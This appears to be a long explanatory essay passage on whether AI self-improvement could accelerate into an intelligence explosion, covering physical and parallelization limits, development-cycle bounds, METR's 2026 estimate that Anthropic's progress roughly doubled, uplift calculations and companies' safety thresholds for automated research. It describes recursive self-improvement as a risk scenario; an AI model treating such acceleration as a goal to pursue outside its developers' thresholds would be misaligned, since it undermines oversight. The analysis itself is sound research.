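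In a larger machine, signals have further to go and take longer to arrive. Packing the chips closer together makes them harder to cool. Running each chip faster takes more energy. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a forum post, assumes that power rises with the square of a chip's clock frequency. Doubling the frequency then halves the time a calculation takes but doubles the energy it uses. After ten such doublings, each calculation would need about a thousand times the energy, and the chip would draw about a million times the power.

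Extra copies of an AI also can't shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. A proof with a million such steps, at a hundredth of a second each, takes nearly three hours whether one copy is running or a billion. The other copies could look for a shorter proof, but one may not exist.

### Better software

To estimate how far software could improve, Davidson and colleagues compare AI training with human learning. They estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and expected training OpenAI's GPT-6, then unreleased, to take about 10^29. If a calculation is equally useful in both, the brain learns about 100,000 times as efficiently.

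The brain isn't the limit, either. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to build brains that a body could feed and carry. Davidson and colleagues allow 4 to 12 further factors of ten for this, for a total of 9 to 17. The midpoint is 13, or about 43 doublings on fixed hardware. At one doubling an hour, developers would use up those improvements in less than two days. The improvements would last 13 years at tenfold a year and 27 years at threefold a year.

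This estimate is very rough, since nobody knows whether a calculation in a language model is as useful as one in a brain. Davidson and colleagues make similar estimates for energy, supposing that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold.

| Route | Estimated room for growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
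| Chips of the present kind | 200-fold | 8 |
| Any chips that erase information | 3 million-fold | 21–22 |
| Energy captured on Earth | 300,000-fold | 18 |
| All the Sun's energy | a further billionfold | 30 |
| Software | 10 trillion-fold | 43 |

Software improvements, the best possible chips and energy captured on Earth would together allow about 80 doublings. Using the Sun's full output would raise that to about 110. On these estimates, progress could double every hour for three to five days before reaching physical limits, if anything could make improvements arrive that quickly.

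### More researchers than the work can use

In the usual economic models of research, a large enough workforce could make progress double every hour. These models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor. If that factor is 1.6, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.7, a company that doubles algorithmic efficiency every 7.6 months would need 220,000 times as many researchers to double it every hour. A company with 2,000 researchers now would need about 440 million, and more once ideas became harder to find. That many machine researchers is conceivable, since Chan and colleagues expect one leading company's chips to run the equivalent of at least millions.

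The economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds this extrapolation implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A second identical factory produces as many goods as the first, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

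The standard models include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still imply that a big enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line could speed this up in a way that extra engineers can't, by letting them run many of the tests at once.

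Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*. Useful research effort is then whichever is smaller, the number of researchers N or the number P that existing tools allow to work productively at the same time:

useful effort = min(N, P)

If N is a million and P is 10,000, a second million researchers would add nothing. Better tools raise P. Trammell's example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents, which lets one project use more compute. But raising P is itself a research problem that takes time.

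A simple calculation shows how P can change the date of a singularity. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles N. Suppose also that progress is proportional to useful effort, and that each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last. N and P start equal, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Growth in P with each doubling of efficiency | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency becomes infinite after |
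|---|---|---|
| Twofold or more | 75% | 4 years |
| 1.6-fold | 94% | 16 years |
| 1.5-fold | 100% | never |

In the first row, P always keeps up with N, so the standard result holds. In the second row, an explosion still happens, but the singularity comes 12 years later. In the third row, growth stays exponential. Trammell describes the same three possibilities and adds that automation may raise the growth rate even where it can't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

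We can't tell from past data which case applies, because researchers have usually been scarcer than the tools for using them. Economists often check whether algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown. If they haven't, neither the standard models nor Trammell's predicts that self-improvement on fixed inputs will explode. If they have, the standard models predict an explosion, but in Trammell's model an explosion also depends on how quickly P rises.

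Two features of AI research keep P down. First, experiments have *serial depth*, meaning some of their calculations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. Second, a laboratory cannot avoid the wait by trying every possibility at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and a device just to store them all would be so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

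The other feature is the difficulty of coordinating many agents, which Lambert also described. Trammell thinks automation could bring a large one-time rise in P, because new copies start with the same knowledge and don't need years of training. But copies share the same biases. Trammell suggests, for example, that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

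This argument concerns the number of researchers, not how good they are. If each AI gets better at choosing experiments, progress can speed up even when P stays the same. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. The argument casts more doubt on when that would happen than on whether it will, because nobody has measured P. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

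### One doubling per cycle

Even with unlimited parallel work, an improvement can't speed up research until a better AI is using it. This delay is the development cycle. Burtsev's model puts a limit on how quickly feedback can work when each cycle takes a fixed time τ.

Let λ be the rate at which a small lead in ability grows, v the speed of progress, and σ the hardening rate. R is the reproduction number, which is above 1 when an extra improvement leads to more than its own size in later ones. A steadily growing lead satisfies

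λ + vσ = vσR e^(−λτ)

The term vσ on the left is the drag from harder research. The right-hand side is the feedback, and the factor e^(−λτ) is there because the feedback comes from the lead as it was one cycle ago. Dividing by vσ gives

1 + λ/(vσ) = R e^(−λτ)

If the lead is growing, λ/(vσ) is positive, so the right-hand side has to be greater than 1. Therefore

λ < ln R / τ

As research speeds up, v rises and λ approaches this limit without reaching it, so a lead always takes longer than τ × ln 2/ln R to double. When R is 2, that bound is one whole cycle.

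| Development cycle | Shortest doubling time at R = 1.1 | At R = 2 | At R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 22 months | 3 months | 6.5 weeks |
| One week | 7 weeks | 1 week | 3.5 days |
| One hour | 7 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes |

Strong feedback can't make up for a slow cycle. Doubling a lead every hour with a one-week cycle would require R to exceed 2^168, or about 4 × 10^50. In Burtsev's main scenarios, R is at most 5.3 and the cycle lasts six months, a length Burtsev considers plausible for current AI development.

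The limit applies only to how fast a lead can grow through feedback. Within one cycle, a laboratory can advance as fast as its chips, experiments and tools allow. But the AI doing the work hasn't been improved yet, so even a burst of discoveries can't speed up later ones in the same cycle.

### Getting the cycle down to an hour

Developers usually use efficiency gains to train smarter models, but they could instead shorten their three-month training runs, as Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out. Each doubling of efficiency would halve the training time, if the work still divides well among the chips. Cutting a run from three months to one hour would take about 11 doublings, a quarter of the estimated 43, and the resulting model would be no smarter.

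Forethought finds that retraining slows an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Its central estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If developers also have to halve the training time, they need a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is bigger if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day run, software reaches infinity in about 16 months with retraining and 5 months without it. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become much shorter by then or improvements that need no retraining are large.

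Those calculations assume that less computation always means less waiting, which can't be true indefinitely. A training run is a chain of updates, each starting from the result of the one before. If a run makes a million updates in three months, each takes about eight seconds. For the same run to finish in an hour, each would have to take 3.6 milliseconds. The speed of light wouldn't prevent this, since light travels more than 1,000 kilometres in that time. But the chips would have to read their memories and exchange results about 2,000 times as fast, or the model would have to learn from far fewer updates.

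The hour would also have to include finding the improvement, testing it and installing it, so the system probably couldn't be retrained from scratch each time. It could instead adjust its own parameters while it worked, for example, and use each improvement immediately. Some improvements need no retraining. Forethought lists better prompts, better tools, more efficient ways of running a model and perhaps fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training. It is quite conceivable that a cycle of these improvements could take only hours, but some of them can produce only limited gains.

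Large experiments would need a replacement too. Researchers would have to predict how a method performs at full scale from theory or from tests lasting minutes. For chips, robots and materials, they would need simulations accurate enough to trust without building anything. Developing those simulations would first require physical measurements, which would still happen at the old pace.

### What a better designer could change

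Signals can't travel faster than light, and only reversible computing could avoid Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The energy available on Earth is also fixed, though a designer might capture more of the Sun's. These physical limits would stop hourly doubling within days, but they aren't why computing capacity takes seven months to double today. That is due to construction times, slow manufacturing, the cost of chips, memory speeds and long training runs, which are matters of engineering and money.

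Physical hardware can double within an hour. In ideal conditions, the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and builds all its molecular machinery from simple nutrients. The three months that a wafer spends in a factory are therefore not a limit set by nature. A designer that could grow computers the way bacteria grow would not need to wait for chip factories. Nobody knows how to do this, and the computers would stop multiplying when they ran out of energy, as bacteria do when they run out of food.

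Serial depth is harder to classify because some chains of steps may have no shortcut, while others are long only because nobody has found a better method. An AI that learned as much from a hundred examples as today's models do from a million would need far fewer updates, and no known physical law prevents that.

Permits, court cases and grid connections are a different sort of obstacle. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people too readily assume capable systems will get around them. In its example, Indian drug companies in the 1990s avoided the expense of Western research by inventing far cheaper manufacturing, but this changed the industry only after years of trials and regulatory work. The example is good evidence that getting around an obstacle takes time, but weaker evidence of how long an AI would need if it could improve without new buildings or products.

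A designer would have to start with today's tools and today's cycle. If the first cycle took three months and each later cycle took half as long as the one before, getting down to about an hour would take 11 halvings and about six months. If each cycle were only 10% shorter than the last, it would take 73 cycles and about two and a half years. Either way, every necessary part of the cycle would have to keep getting shorter. If one test had to run for a day, such as checking whether a new component overheats in continuous use, the cycle would take at least a day however fast everything else became.

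## What do measurements up to late 2026 show?

In November 2026, researchers began arguing about a rough doubling of the pace at which one company's models improve. This bears on the question of a threshold because AI's own help with research may have caused most of the change. The change is much smaller than a doubling within hours, which no one has measured in any part of AI development.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

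The evidence comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, study its records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

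METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch AI's own version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so the company made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

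The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

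Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is hard to doubt that the pace increased, since even the lowest of METR's estimates is above 1. The size of the increase is much less certain, partly because Anthropic's progress was rather slow just before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster.

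Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the newer internal models rule out a single jump in level with no lasting change of pace. Public models alone could suggest such a jump. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored almost six points above the company's old trend line in spring 2026, while Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was close to the line. METR dated each model by the day most employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline.

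Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. The evidence METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

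### How much of the increase comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, that is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

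The interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI's help people can now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how large AI's share was. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

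Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. The argument concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the final model. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute to test the ideas with. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

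software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company also gives them four times as much compute as the old trend would have provided. Software then improves four times as fast. With the productivity gain alone, it would have improved 2.1 times as fast, and with the extra compute alone, 1.9 times.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic expanded its research compute because AI had made it worth having, then AI caused the whole increase in an ordinary sense. But self-sustaining acceleration continues without growth in outside inputs, and extra chips are an outside input unless revenue from AI pays for them. Tadepalli's way of counting therefore seems better for the feedback threshold.

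### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

The calculation first assumes that AI causes the whole doubling through better algorithms, while training compute grows as before. Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. To raise the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra uses a range of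 two to three.

The next assumption is that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, and that AI increases only the labour. Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms requires four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so an uplift that doubled the pace at first would no longer be enough to double it several months later. That brings the estimate to roughly tenfold, which Cotra calls very uncertain. It lies between Greenblatt's guess of fivefold and the fortyfold that Anthropic's earlier estimate implies.

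Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many staff would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Vinge's newborn mind, which doubles its speed every hour, would become ten times faster in about three hours and twenty minutes.

The estimated labour uplift depends heavily on the first step. Suppose the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, which is METR's figure with other developers included, and AI caused 80% of the increase. If algorithms and compute contributed equally at the start, algorithms need to improve only about 1.64 times as fast, which implies a labour uplift of 2.7, the square of that number. Extra compute for experiments also lowers the estimate. If algorithms improve three times as fast but researchers have twice the compute that the old trend would have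 given them, the labour uplift is 4.5 instead of 9.

Cotra finds some support in reports from Anthropic employees. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated by emoji vote that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A twelvefold speedup in individual work is compatible with a doubled overall pace, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

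### Why a doubled pace can fade

Cotra's last step also shows why a faster pace does not necessarily sustain itself. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises each year by an amount proportional to research effort, and hiring and new chips triple that effort every year. Efficiency then also triples every year. Now suppose AI triples research effort once and helps no further.

| Time since AI tripled research effort | Pace of algorithmic progress compared with the old pace |
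|---|---|
| Start | 3 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.1 times |

After a one-off boost, algorithms end up about three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, but their efficiency goes back to growing at its old rate. The pace stays doubled only if the uplift keeps rising. METR's data suggest that the uplift has kept rising for about a year, which makes a one-off boost less likely. The data don't show what would happen if Anthropic stopped hiring and adding chips, because it kept doing both.

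There was a similar speed-up two years earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and the length of software tasks that models can complete began growing 40% faster that October. Around that time, models were beginning to reason at length before answering, and companies were putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. AI's help with research can hardly have been the main cause, because AI still made experienced programmers slower in a trial by Joel Becker and colleagues in early 2025. A new method can apparently nearly double the pace of progress without a strong feedback loop.

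A fourth metric that Epoch AI examined, based on a test called WeirdML, did not show the change and fit a single straight line throughout. Models in that test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers had not trained them for such conditions. The 2026 acceleration may also appear on only some measures, since the evidence for it comes from tasks with clear answers.

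A total can grow faster each year even when the growth of its parts doesn't speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if one company's revenue triples every year and another's grows tenfold from a starting share of one tenth, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Someone who saw only the total might think that a feedback loop was getting stronger.

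### Is one index point worth 15% more research?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how far the loop is from the feedback threshold. Their calibration uses two estimates. First, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that efficiency doubles when effort doubles. Second, each doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 4.5 points.

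Without outside help, those 4.5 points must therefore double research productivity, or the next doubling will take longer than the last. That is at least 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would be past the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. They spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which gives a compound gain of 9% per point. That is well short of 15%, and they think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate.

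Replacing the fourfold uplift with the twelvefold uplift from October 2026, and keeping the span at 16 points, gives 17%, which is above the threshold. But the staff who reported the twelvefold uplift were using a much better model, so the span must also be longer than 16 points. Anthropic put its earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year. At that pace until October 2025 and 1.9 times that pace afterwards, its best model would have gained about 35 points since February 2025. If the pace rose only 1.1-fold after October 2025, the gain would be about 24 points.

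The last column of the table uses Cotra's assumption that labour counts for only half of research, so research as a whole speeds up by the square root of the uplift. The last row covers only the rise from fourfold to twelvefold between March and October 2026.

| Uplift | Index points | Gain per point in researchers' work | Gain per point in research as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 16 | 9% | 4% |
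| 12-fold | 35 | 7% | 4% |
| 12-fold | 24 | 11% | 5% |
| 3-fold (from 4 to 12) | 15 | 8% | 4% |

None of these figures reaches 15%. In the last column, which is the one to compare with the threshold, the loop is only about a quarter to a third as strong as it would have to be. The last row shows no sign that each point has recently become more valuable, but this evidence is weak because it compares a careful survey with an emoji poll. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale as Epoch AI's.

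The 15% threshold is uncertain. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort has only tripled each year, progress is much easier than the calibration assumes, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The figures for researchers' own work would reach that threshold, but the figures for research as a whole would not. The threshold could just as plausibly be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, companies are getting less progress from that effort, and the threshold is above 15%.

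Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 or 35 points would be slow to show such a rise.

### Naam's case, before and after November

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion from the same model. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks, but real research is harder than benchmarks and each step forward takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, but added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that "I could well be next."

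Simple calculations give estimates in that range. If the true uplift over the 16 points was twofold, and labour counts for half of research, each point added about 2%, roughly a seventh of what the threshold requires. With the twelvefold uplift over 35 points, the loop would have to be about four times stronger to reach the threshold. With Cotra's tenfold uplift, it would have to be between four and five times stronger.

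The November data weaken Naam's claim that progress wasn't accelerating, especially since the clearest evidence came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could see. They do much less to weaken the claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. A large uplift spread over a large gain in capability gives a modest return per point, and that return determines whether acceleration can continue on fixed inputs. Cotra's reasoning also supports one of Naam's arguments, because it implies that Anthropic now needs an ever-larger uplift to keep its new pace.

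Better measurements could still show that Naam is wrong. The shortfall is a factor of four or five under one set of assumptions and about two under another. A new method that made AI good at choosing experiments might quickly close the shortfall in either case.

### The lines that companies have drawn

Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from automation, not from faster growth in compute. This threshold is a trend break with a condition about its cause. Progress could cross it with a loop strength well below 1, or fall short of it with a loop strength just above 1 if the loop had not yet had time to raise the pace enough.

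Anthropic's position relative to this line was disputed for most of the year. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also thought the staff survey Anthropic relied on was weak evidence.

Anthropic's next report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also noted. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident in that rating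 than before, because the models had reached the top of the best task-based tests.

METR could also read the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

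The estimate was so uncertain and so close to the company's own warning level that the choice between "not yet two" and "about two" was mostly one of presentation. The choice still mattered, because readers could learn only from "about two" that the company may have passed that level.

In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. The policy counts what the company expects as well as what it observes, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before its pace had doubled.

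Other companies have set different thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "Critical" level, which is above "High", if it acts as a superhuman research scientist or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 has one level for AI that makes progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

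OpenAI's level is a fivefold pace of progress and Anthropic's is a doubled pace, so OpenAI could be well past Anthropic's level and still far from its own. All these levels are defined by how fast progress is or how much of the work AI can do. None depends on whether acceleration would continue if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing.

### How the data changed forecasts

Mowshowitz says METR's findings moved many people towards earlier dates. The doubling came several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Cotra thinks that, taken at face value, the findings point to much earlier dates than *AI 2027* and most other outside researchers had projected. Cunningham and colleagues report that forecasts were cautious in August 2025, when experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records 8%, that effective compute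 (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

Mowshowitz also quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

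That condition matters most. The acceleration can compound only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the next gain requires, or if growth in chips makes up the difference. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and a year of further acceleration could come partly from planned growth in compute.

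In a very different forecast in September, Naam expected AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology but saw no evidence of a sudden explosion to superintelligence any time soon. If broad abilities lag behind narrow ones, as Cunningham and colleagues think likely in the near term, scores on well-specified tasks could keep accelerating and Naam's forecast could still be right.

The November measurements can't show which of these forecasts is right, because both sides expect fast progress on the kind of task measured. But they do make it harder to defend long forecasts by arguing that AI isn't helping much with research. Even people who studied the question closely had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

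### Which measurements could reveal a crossing?

Benchmark scores alone can't show that the self-improvement loop has passed the feedback threshold, because new methods, more chips and a changing mix of companies can also change the trend in scores. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it would help most if AI companies published how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Companies still don't publish their spending on running AI models, which may be the fastest-growing part of the research effort.

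The hardest number to find is how much one more index point adds to research productivity. A company could assign teams at random to an older or a newer model and compare what they achieve. A gain of 15% per point would be easy to miss with models one point apart, because research projects vary so much in size, but with models five points apart it would compound to a doubling. If the newer model made teams 1.3 times as productive over that five-point gap, the gain would be about 5% per point. The company could repeat the trial with each generation to see whether that figure was rising.

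Such a trial would have to count finished improvements to models. Lines of code and employees' own estimates are easier to collect, but METR's earlier research found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The trial should also cover several kinds of research, because AI probably helps some much more than others.

The effect of compute needs a separate trial. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI labour where human labour would cost too much. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make if they had twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost no progress, more capable AI will soon add little without more compute.

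The most direct test would hold inputs fixed. A company could give one research group a constant staff and supply of chips for a year, let it use each new model it built, and record how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took. If each doubling took less time than the last, the self-improvement loop would be above the threshold for that kind of research. The group could not use improvements from the rest of the company, because the result would then partly reflect work done on other groups' chips.
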